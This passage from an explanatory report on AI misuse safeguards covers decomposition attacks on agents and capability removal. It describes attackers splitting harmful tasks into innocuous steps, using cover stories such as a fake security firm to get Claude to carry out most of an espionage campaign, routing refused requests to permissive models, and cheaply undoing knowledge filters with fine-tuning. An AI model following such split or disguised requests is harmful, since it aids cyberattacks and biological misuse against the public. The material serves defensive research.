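Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given each task whole, and completed at most 2.8%. The researchers then gave the same agents each task as separate instructions and cleared the conversation after each instruction, as if the instructions came from different accounts. The six agents refused at some point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of these tasks and completed 42.7% to 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0% when the tasks were split.

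A small model without refusals completed none of the whole tasks, so the attackers needed a capable agent. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes, and refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, so the result does not suggest that newer models are better at recognising the attack.

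DecompBench included no honest users who wanted the same steps, so it can't show how many of them a stricter agent would turn away. Its tasks also came from a process designed to produce harmless-looking steps, which favours the attacker because real projects may not divide into such steps as easily.

Agents may still be easier to monitor than chatbots in one respect. A user can combine a chatbot's answers on a private computer, where the service can't see them, but the DecompBench agents left their work in shared databases and files, and each step built on earlier changes. Someone with access to those systems could see the changes accumulate even if every instruction came from a new account. Sun and colleagues note that trusted records of what tools did would be new evidence, which their theorem doesn't cover. But the model's operator may not have these records when the agent works on somebody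 else's systems.

### An espionage campaign with a cover story

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used both pretext and decomposition in a campaign whose suspicious activity it first detected in mid-September (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the attackers convinced Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

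Kothamasu and colleagues point out that the attackers also divided the operation into phases and smaller tasks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Claude accepted a claim that genuine security firms also make, and Anthropic stopped the campaign after it noticed suspicious activity and investigated. This supports monitoring accounts over time, but Claude had already done much of the work by then. A model without offensive skills could not have done that work, whatever the attackers claimed.

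Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more cases. In one, an Iranian group used free accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations to develop tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. When the group divided the work into smaller tasks over later sessions, the safeguards held up less consistently, though Anthropic gives no figure. This resembles the DecompBench result, but in a real operation.

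Other actors in the same report both split up their requests and misrepresented themselves. A buyer for Russian customers sent supplier searches and requests for quotes that Anthropic calls individually mundane, and had Claude draft emails that hid who would receive the goods. In another case, eight of the nine accounts linked to a team developing military drones had done only ordinary freelance work, so a monitor that judged those eight by their own requests would have found nothing wrong.

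### Five biology cases

The same report describes five biology projects, and the evidence that exposed them differed from case to case. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Case | What the classifiers did | Signs of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily | Blocked the requests | A platform that hid its users' location and sent refused requests to another company's model |
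| Planning of bird flu experiments | Kept the work off the stronger models | Access from an unsupported region through US servers, with an anonymous email address |
| Grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | Let it through | A reseller's account, with servers in common with a banned network of accounts |
| Collection and design of venom toxins, with a medical aim | Largely let it through | Evasion of regional limits |
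| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely let it through | Evasion of regional limits, and instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague |

In the first two cases, the classifiers needed only the content. The blocked grant application also named a military research institute, which helped prompt a wider investigation. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that the models helped mainly with clerical work. Here, intent recognition did much of what its supporters promise, on topics that Anthropic had specifically trained its classifiers to block.

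In the other three cases, the content wasn't enough to tell a disguised request from an honest one. Opus 5 drafted the whole smallpox-family application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed it because it described research on weakening a virus, which has obvious medical uses, but the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus. The classifiers let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

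Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so the users' concealment gave it a reason to act when the scientific content of their requests did not. But concealment is poor evidence of harmful intent, because a scientist in an unsupported country who only wants a better research assistant has the same reason to hide their location. An attacker at a real institution in a supported country might also not need to hide theirs.

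An honest user can also unknowingly help a harmful programme. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had used a chatbot, even a perfect lie detector would have detected no deception. To catch such a programme, a service needs to know about the institution behind the user.

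At least one operator could easily get new identities. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down the platform in the first case, and its operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models. The operator presented this code as a fix for excessive refusals, another pretext, which was believable because developers often complain about such refusals. The platform's customers also reached Claude through a service that kept no data, so Anthropic lacked the records it would need to link their requests.

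Anthropic detected and reported all these cases itself, and it chose the most notable ones, so they don't show how many careful attackers went unnoticed. It concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users in trusted access programmes, supported by account information and retained data. Even with that information, telling misuse from honest research takes considerable judgement. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

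## Whether a model without the knowledge can still be used for harm

If a service often can't tell a disguised request from an honest one, a developer has good reason to want a model that couldn't help the attacker anyway. Critics of capability removal doubt that deleting knowledge produces such a model. Suppose a developer has completely removed a hazardous domain, and an attacker still needs pieces A, B and C. What happens next depends on C:

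- C is a rare fact inside the removed domain. The model answers A and B but can't answer C, so the task fails.
- C is ordinary knowledge, like A and B. The developer never removed any of it, and the attack works as before.
- C is a rare fact that the model lacks, but the attacker finds it elsewhere and pastes it into the prompt, or the model finds it with a search tool. The model can then use it together with everything else it knows.

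### One missing piece

Removal only has to deny the attacker one piece. Suppose a model gets each of three pieces, A, B and C, right 90% of the time, and removing the domain cuts this to 5% for C. The chance of getting all three right falls from about 73% to about 4%, even though A and B are as easy to obtain as before.

An attacker can make up for some of the missing knowledge by asking repeatedly, provided the answers are easy to check. Sixty independent guesses at 5% would give about a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Someone writing software can test each version by running it, while someone working with a pathogen has to do an experiment. Other things being equal, a missing fact should therefore delay a biological project for longer than a cyberattack. Repetition also helps less if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

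### Pieces made of ordinary knowledge

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing knowledge from a model can fail to remove a harmful capability. A developer can try to delete a particular fact, but a capability is spread through the model's parameters and comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes across several fields. A harmful capability can therefore arise from facts that are all harmless. For example, a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts after its developer has removed its knowledge of exploits. A test that covers only the removed facts would not detect this.

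The paper bases its argument on other people's research and has no experiments of its own. Some of its warnings are speculative, including the suggestion that a model might make up for deleted chemical knowledge by finding other routes that are harder to detect. Three of its authors, Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, later worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they evidently think removal is worth pursuing despite its limits.

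*Decomposition*, a web page by Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, claims more bluntly that split tasks bypass unlearning because they rely on common domain knowledge. The page gives no data. *Decomposition as a Long-Term LLM Safety Flaw*, an unfinished draft by Reworr from the same group, tested commercial chat models but did not compare them with unlearned or filtered ones.

Tests on commercial models can't show whether a model without the knowledge can still be used for harm, because outsiders don't know what knowledge those models lack. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers already do some basic filtering of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues examined the public statements of developers who mentioned such filtering in 2025 and found no precise account of what the developers had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. If someone completes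 a harmful task on one of these models by splitting it up, the pieces may have required only ordinary knowledge, or the filter may have missed the dangerous material.

The experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues, described earlier, did not test capability removal but provides some evidence about it. In the office tasks they split up, the agent mainly had to read and change business records. No developer would remove that skill from an office assistant, so capability removal offers almost no protection against this kind of fraud.

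Removal looks more promising on the biology questions that Brown and colleagues used. To answer them, weak models needed a strong model's answers to smaller questions, so the strong model must have supplied something that they lacked, and a filtered strong model might lack it too. A direct test would be to ask a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one the same smaller questions. O'Brien and colleagues have released such a pair, but their unfiltered model knows so little biology that the comparison would probably reveal little about frontier models.

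### Working out what the developer left out

Even a rare fact may not stay missing, because the model may be able to deduce it from what remains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard that takes this into account. Let K be the set of facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. The model has *deeply unlearned* a target fact k if:

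k cannot be deduced from K without U, using the rules in R

Suppose a developer deletes from a model the fact that Omar is Lina's father. If the model still knows that Sara is Lina's mother and Omar is Sara's husband, it can infer the deleted fact using the rule that a mother's husband is the father. To prevent this, the developer has to delete one of the other two facts as well, but preferably not both, since honest users may want them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* points out that TOFU and MUSE, two common tests of unlearning, don't check for this kind of reconstruction.

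*Do LLMs Really Forget?* describes a way to check whether an unlearned fact can still be inferred from what the model knows. The researchers collect the related facts that the model still holds and how certain it is of each. They give these to a stronger model, tell it to use nothing else, and ask it to rate how well it can infer the unlearned fact. They also compare some of its ratings with those of human experts.

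This approach suits disguised misuse because the stronger model makes the inference outside the unlearned model, much as an attacker would combine its answers on a private computer. A model too weak to connect the facts itself could pass an ordinary test and still give an attacker everything needed to connect them.

Deduction from stated facts is the simpler case. A filter can also remove every document that states a fact but leave many that hint at it, each of which would look harmless by itself.

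In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can piece together such hints. They gave each of five real cities a meaningless label, such as City 50337, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distances and directions between these cities and known ones. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't infer a location just from a nearby city.

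The researchers then asked the model about the labelled cities, without showing it the statements again or letting it reason in writing. On average, it named the right city 56% of the time. When they asked which food people commonly eat there and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, it gave the correct dish a probability of 57%.

Another experiment used coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each training example showed at most a few, so the model had to pool evidence from many examples. The researchers used the probabilities the models gave to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

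GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them. But the models' performance was unreliable, especially when the hidden pattern was complicated, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. They had also made the task easier by preparing training data full of relevant clues, whereas clues to a real hazardous fact would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents.

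*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related result for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The researchers taught it facts about invented chatbots and then trained it on examples of how the chatbots behaved. GPT-4o could use the facts to infer which chatbot had produced the examples, though not for every behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

The more capable model did better in both studies, and today's leading models are far more capable than any tested in them. The reassurance Treutlein and colleagues offered in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can infer, although neither study shows a model recovering a dangerous fact.

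Developers can reduce the risk by filtering broadly. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed many harmless documents, and so probably many hints as well. Any hints that remained were not enough to lift a model of that size above chance on the researchers' hardest test, but a larger model might infer more from them.

### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

An attacker who knows or can find the missing fact doesn't need the model to infer it. Models can learn from material in their prompts, an ability called *in-context learning*. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use the title's word for what happens when someone uses this ability to reintroduce knowledge that a model has lost or never had. If X is the removed knowledge, then approximately:

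unlearned model's answer, with X in the prompt = original model's answer

They illustrate this with animals. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if its developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so a user can restore the concept by defining it in one sentence. Removing those features too would damage what the model knows about zebras.

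The argument also applies to filtering training data, because the animal example assumes perfect removal. Unlearning can't do better than a model that never saw the material, and even that model can read a definition in a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who removes knowledge must still filter prompts and answers to stop users from putting the knowledge back. They acknowledge that this filtering has limits too, including the decomposition problem that Glukhov and colleagues described. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

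How much the attacker has to supply depends on what knowledge the model still has. One sentence is enough for the tiger because the model has all the parts. A model with no knowledge of animals would need an explanation of every feature. Removing a wide area of knowledge therefore makes the attacker's job harder, even if the attacker can still supply information in the prompt, but it also takes more away from honest users.

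#### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this using 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the material behind WMDP. For each abstract, they asked a language model to write a multiple-choice question that an expert could answer from memory, that a non-expert would find hard without help, and that anyone could easily answer with the abstract in front of them. They then tested their models on the questions *closed-book*, from memory, and *open-book*, with the abstract in the prompt.

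The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so the filter didn't stop them from using biology they were given. Filtered models with added circuit breaking resisted answering even though the answer was in the text, as did models that also received *latent adversarial training*, in which researchers disturb a model's activations to provoke unwanted behaviour and train the model to avoid it.

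Circuit breaking also helped when the prompt contained examples instead of the answer. One such attack put 16 other questions with their answers before the real question. Filtering alone worked better against it than no defence but worse than circuit breaking, and the two together resisted it.

This success is partly due to intent recognition, because circuit breaking depends on the text looking hazardous to the model, regardless of who supplies it or why. The model could also resist a student who pastes in an abstract from the same field and asks what it means. An attacker might avoid that resistance by rewriting the passage in innocuous terms, which the open-book test didn't include.

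None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text, probably because each half of the attack defeats a different defence. The earlier retraining tests showed that even training on Wikipedia quickly disables circuit breaking, and the supplied text provides the knowledge that filtering left out. The attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model the whole subject, which was the part of undoing a filter that took the most time and resources.

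This is a serious weakness in open-weight models. On a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, users can only supply text, so filtering combined with circuit breaking or a separate classifier should hold up better. Filtering may also be easier to undo in models that aren't trained on ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can reverse it at relatively low cost in models trained on protein sequences, and recommends also controlling access to models and data.

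### Whether someone with the text still needs the model

O'Brien and colleagues respond to the open-book result by arguing that an attacker who can give the model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. If so, a filtered model may answer the question without providing any uplift.

Their own test fits this reply because they designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract to answer. A model that reads the abstract and picks the right option has therefore done nothing that the person couldn't do. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the reply holds for harder material. A real project might involve dozens of papers that use different methods and sometimes contradict each other, and a person may be able to find them all without understanding them. Helping people understand difficult documents is one of the main uses of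 language models.

A filtered model might also be bad at this, because it may lack the background to tell which paper matters or to notice a mistake. In Rathi and Radford's study, the models trained on filtered data often used medical words when answering health questions, but almost always used them wrongly. One told the user that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Those models were small and had no reference text, so they are only weak evidence about what a large model could do with good reference texts.

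The open-book test doesn't measure the effects of searching, because O'Brien and colleagues put the right abstract into the prompt. A model searching the live web would have to know enough to think of useful search terms, recognise relevant results and reject unreliable ones. If it had never seen a field's vocabulary, it might struggle to think of the terms. On a hosted service, the operator could also screen the searches and the pages they returned. But a model that searches tirelessly and reads many languages could find documents that the attacker would have missed.

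The reply is weakest where the model does the work instead of explaining it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers could presumably have read about network intrusion themselves. Claude was useful to them because it did most of the work. A person who has a manual still gains a lot from an agent that can follow it, and a filtered model with strong general programming skills might be such an agent. How much of the work the model could still do after removal depends on whether the developer removed only facts or the skill as well.

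An uplift experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would give novices the same documents and a harmless task of similar difficulty, with some working alone, some using a filtered model and some using an unfiltered one. If the filtered model's users did no better than the people working alone, the reply would be right for that task. If they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model's users, removal would have achieved little against anyone who could find the documents.

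### Recognising a hazardous request without the knowledge

Removal could also weaken intent recognition. Barez and colleagues warn that deleting dual-use knowledge may create blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in a new setting. A model that knows nothing about pathogens might similarly fail to see why a request about one is dangerous. If someone then supplied the missing facts, the model would have little ability to recognise what they were for.

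In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell medical words from other words. The probe worked only slightly worse on models trained on filtered data than on models trained on unfiltered data. It did worst on small models trained with token filtering, and the gap closed as models grew. A model can thus lack knowledge of a subject and still recognise that a text is about it.

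The probe did worse at distinguishing two areas within medicine. In the models trained on filtered data, it struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that developers can't expect such models to treat several removed subjects differently. A developer who wanted a model to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease would have to leave neurology in the training data.

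The filtering method also affected refusals. Models that had never seen the medical tokens became more likely to refuse health questions, while models that had read the tokens without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's explanation that the models were mainly separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

That ability is useful against an open request in technical language, but it could fail against a disguised one. Other researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text become worse at identifying toxicity. Rathi and Radford explain the difference by saying that a toxic sentence can consist of words the model has often seen in harmless contexts, so the model can't recognise it by its unfamiliarity. Disguised misuse is closer to toxicity in this respect, because pieces A and B use ordinary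 words and an attacker who has to supply C can explain it in ordinary words too. But a student who asks an honest question using a technical term unfamiliar to the model may get a refusal.

The developer of a hosted service can avoid this problem by offering the public a filtered model and screening requests with a separate, unfiltered one. The screening model can return a score without revealing the knowledge removed from the public model. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because releasing the screening model would also release that knowledge.

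## Whether hazardous skill can be separated from general skill

Filtering, unlearning and localization all rely on a developer being able to remove a hazardous ability and leave the rest of the model intact. How well this works seems to depend on whether the ability is mostly knowledge of facts or mostly skill.

A fact, in this sense, is a particular piece of information that a model can't easily work out from everything else it knows. For example, a model that has never seen a given protein or a close relative can't work out the order of that protein's building blocks by reasoning about proteins in general. A skill is an ability to do a kind of task, and many skills share steps with other tasks. Someone looking for security flaws reads code, guesses where it might go wrong, runs it and revises the guess. Ordinary debugging takes the same steps, so a model that improves at debugging should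 also improve at finding security flaws, even if its developer never trains it to do so.

Most hazardous abilities combine general skill with knowledge specific to the subject. A developer can test how much an ability depends on that knowledge by leaving the subject out of training, improving the model in general, and checking whether its performance on the subject still rises. Anthropic did something close to this with its commercial models in 2026, and researchers did a more controlled version with models of proteins.

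### Holding back cyber skill at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic worried mainly about the model's ability to write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models had two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded on 15.

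Anthropic then tried to keep this skill out of the models it sells to everyone. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, later in April, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training, without explaining how. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi described the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, although Anthropic reported a notable improvement in advanced software engineering. A successful reduction would produce this pattern, but a modest upgrade might have left cyber ability about level anyway.

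Quartz reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic thinks any cyber skill in Opus 5, which came out in July, probably comes from general improvement.

Two of Anthropic's tests show what happened. In the first, OSS-Fuzz, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and must find a flaw, with no hint about where to look, and then exploit it. It scores 0.2 for a crash that corrupts memory and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. In the second, the model gets crashes that an earlier Claude model found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and must turn one into a working exploit. Anthropic ran 250 trials per model in a test version of Firefox's JavaScript engine that lacked some of the browser's defences. It switched off its own safeguards for all the results below.

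| Model | Firefox: at least partial success | Firefox: full exploit | OSS-Fuzz: any score | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | – | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 80% | 13 |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much less likely to finish an exploit. In the Firefox test, the two models made at least some progress about equally often. Mythos 5 turned 98% of its trials with progress into full exploits, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. The OSS-Fuzz results also show a gap, but 4 and 13 successes out of 830 are too few to estimate its size with much confidence.

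Withholding the training didn't keep the skill at its old level. Opus 4.8 produced a full Firefox exploit in about one trial in eleven, and Opus 5 did so in more than half.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also varies a lot from test to test. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, Mythos 5 produced 132 and Opus 4.8 produced two. On a set of simulated operations with many dependent stages, built by the AI security company Irregular, Opus 5 solved 33.7%, Mythos 5 47.0% and Opus 4.8 24.4%. thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that on another exploit test, Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours.

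The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged an early version of Opus 5 similar to both Mythos models at breaking into simulated company networks. Opus 5 completed one network attack in eight of ten attempts. On a harder network that no model has fully solved, it got one step further than any previous model but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. The institute builds its networks around weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get through such networks with patience and broad competence and may never need to write a difficult exploit, which could be why Opus 5 did so well. The institute cautions that nobody was defending the networks.

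Some tests may be too easy to show a gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in exploit skill. The bug-finding half of OSS-Fuzz may have a similar problem, since the three strongest models in the table all score between 76% and 80%.

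In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, its best model, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the company's cyber tests, including the four exploit tests described here.

### What the Claude comparison can show

The ideal experiment would compare Opus 5 with a model identical to it except for added cyber training, and Mythos 5 does not meet that condition. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter report on the launch, Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained when it came out, so part of its lead may come from general skill. A model that was only better at long tasks would also pull ahead when the time limit rises from two hours to six.

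Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many tests outside cybersecurity and beats it on some, so a general weakness probably doesn't explain an exploit gap as wide as the one in the Firefox test. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. Practice probably matters more for finishing exploits than for finding flaws. Finding flaws is close to programmers' everyday work, but finishing an exploit means getting past defences that exist only to stop exploits, which few programmers ever need to do.

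The comparison also tests a fairly weak form of removal. Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but the model still trained on public websites, from which it presumably learned much about security. Filtering out the security text, or confining what the model learned from it to parameters that the developer then deletes, might have left a larger gap.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits suggests a limit to what filtering could do. The known exploits for a flaw made public in 2023 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the researchers behind ExploitBench, had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Lee said that no public information existed on the technique, so no filter could have removed a description of it. The model probably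 learned the components from articles about other flaws, which a broad enough filter would catch. That filter would also catch a lot of material on how browsers manage memory, which honest programmers need.

Withholding training did delay the hazardous skills. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by late July a model without cyber training had passed it at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. Opus 5 also passed it on ExploitBench, averaging 10.14 of the 16 measured abilities to Mythos Preview's 9.90, although Anthropic allowed more trials and, it seems, more time in the later test. Opus 5 was still behind on full Firefox exploits. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months, and on some measures it took about two months.

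A delay of a few months is worth having if defenders use it. The flaws used in the Firefox test no longer affect an up-to-date browser, because Mozilla fixed them in the next version. But developers have to renew the delay with each generation of models, and it lasts only as long as other developers' models lack the skill too.

Anthropic did not rely on the delay. It put Opus 5 behind cyber classifiers much like Fable 5's because the model approached Mythos 5 in some cases. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, classifiers had a much larger effect than withheld training. With them on, the model's success rate at reproducing known flaws fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and it scored zero on the Firefox test. However, the requests for attacks in those tests were undisguised.

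### Protein models that never saw a virus

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, provides the controlled comparison that Anthropic's models lack. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the popular ESM-2 family. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data, for the same number of steps.

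They compared four filters, each wider than the last:

- proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries
- proteins from all viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus
- proteins from all viruses
- all of these plus any non-viral protein that closely resembles a viral one, about 4.8% of the entries

The models then had to fill in hidden amino acids, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins and changed little on other proteins. The damage grew with model size. The score for predicting mutation effects is a rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the mutations in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is no better than chance. Filtering had no clear effect on this score below 650 million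 parameters, but lowered it by 0.068 at that size and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

Rathi and Radford's token filtering showed the same trend with size, and the reason in the protein models is simple. Every model improves as it grows, but the unfiltered ones improve faster on viral proteins. Dividing one improvement by the other gives a measure of how much of the ability comes from general competence:

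retained share = improvement of the filtered model / improvement of the unfiltered model

As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, scores on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral data. The filtered model therefore kept 36% of the gain, compared with 99% on other proteins. This share would be near zero if skill on viral proteins consisted only of facts specific to viruses, and near 100% if it required no viral data. The 36% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%.

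The same mixture appears within the subject. At the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's fitness, meaning how well it does its job, more than predictions of its stability. Presumably a model can learn what keeps a protein stable from proteins of any kind, while a viral protein's job is specific to viruses. Extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only raised the largest filtered model's score on one set of viral tests from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, it closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training and stayed ahead.

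A widening gap does not by itself show that models are getting safer. The gap measures how much worse the filtered model is than it might have been, but an attacker cares about what the model can do. The filtered protein models still got better at viral mutations as they grew, and the Opus models also got better at exploits.

#### How cheaply the ability came back

The researchers next trained filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed. At every size, the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the roughly 315 billion in the original training. Larger models needed more computation to recover. On the task of filling in hidden amino acids, the 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly three to six times as much as the 650-million-parameter one. Even so, the most expensive recovery cost under 80 dollars.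 The researchers estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter would also cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable text.

The estimate for the protein models leaves out the work of finding the data, which is reasonable because most of it is public. The results are more favourable to removal where the data isn't public. When the researchers filtered out only some viruses, the models got worse mainly on those viruses and did not make up the loss from what they had learned about others. Controlling access to data on a dangerous virus family could therefore prevent a model from learning about it and leave an attacker without the data to retrain the model.

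The study has several limits. The researchers trained each model only once. Even without filtering, ESM-2 models predict viral proteins poorly, and about three quarters of the drop in performance on the amino-acid task came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predict best. For several other families, the unfiltered models had little skill for the filter to remove. The tests also measure prediction, and nobody knows how much a drop in these scores reduces the danger.

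It is also unclear how well the results apply to chatbots. A protein model only predicts sequences, whereas a general model can deduce or look up some of what it lacks. The retained share for a task like finding software flaws is probably much higher than 36%, but nobody can calculate it for Opus 5 without the missing comparison model.

### Requests that draw on ordinary skill

Suppose one piece of a disguised project is a request to explain why a program crashes. If the developer weakened the model's ability to follow code enough to stop the attacker, the model could no longer debug. Better unlearning or a more careful filter wouldn't help, because the attacker's task and honest programming require the same skill.

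Removal helps more if piece C is the specialised step of finishing an exploit. Opus 5 fails at that step more often than Mythos 5, and the attacker can't get around the weakness by rewording the request. Repeated attempts would weaken this protection, as they do with a missing fact. A model that succeeds in 52.4% of trials would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent trials, but trials on the same flaw aren't independent, so the true figure is lower. The attacker could also take the flaws that Opus 5 finds to another model that is better at exploits, a kind of combination that Jones and colleagues tested.

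In biology, removal is more likely to work when a project depends on particular data, such as the sequences of a rare virus family. Not all biological ability depends on such data. On Anthropic's automated chemical and biological tests, which include modelling RNA sequences, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and slightly better on some, although the company judged Mythos 5 the stronger model on other evidence. Filtering out viral data would not remove the general reasoning that helps a scientist plan an experiment or analyse results, and someone with a hidden purpose can use the same reasoning.

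Before choosing a defence, a developer could measure the retained share for a given subject by training a series of small models with and without that subject. But some skills don't appear in small models. In the ExploitBench results that Cheng and colleagues describe, no model before Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the JavaScript engine's protective sandbox. Small models would have scored zero there with or without cyber training, so comparing them would not have shown whether the skill could be separated.

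## What each strategy costs legitimate researchers

A classifier denies an honest researcher an answer whenever it mistakes a legitimate request for a dangerous one. Capability removal avoids this error, but it can make a model worse at subjects its developer meant to keep. Mistaken refusals are much easier to measure than this loss of ability, because anyone with access to a model can send it harmless questions and count how many it declines.

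### Counting refusals in biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, did this for 52 models from ten developers. The team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Fifteen experts with doctorates in virology, microbiology and related fields wrote 542 prompts, and the researchers kept a prompt only if the reviewers agreed on it. The prompts fall into three tiers:

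| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Only specially vetted people who test whether the safeguards work |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses | Verified scientists |
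| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and basic questions about risky topics | Everyone |

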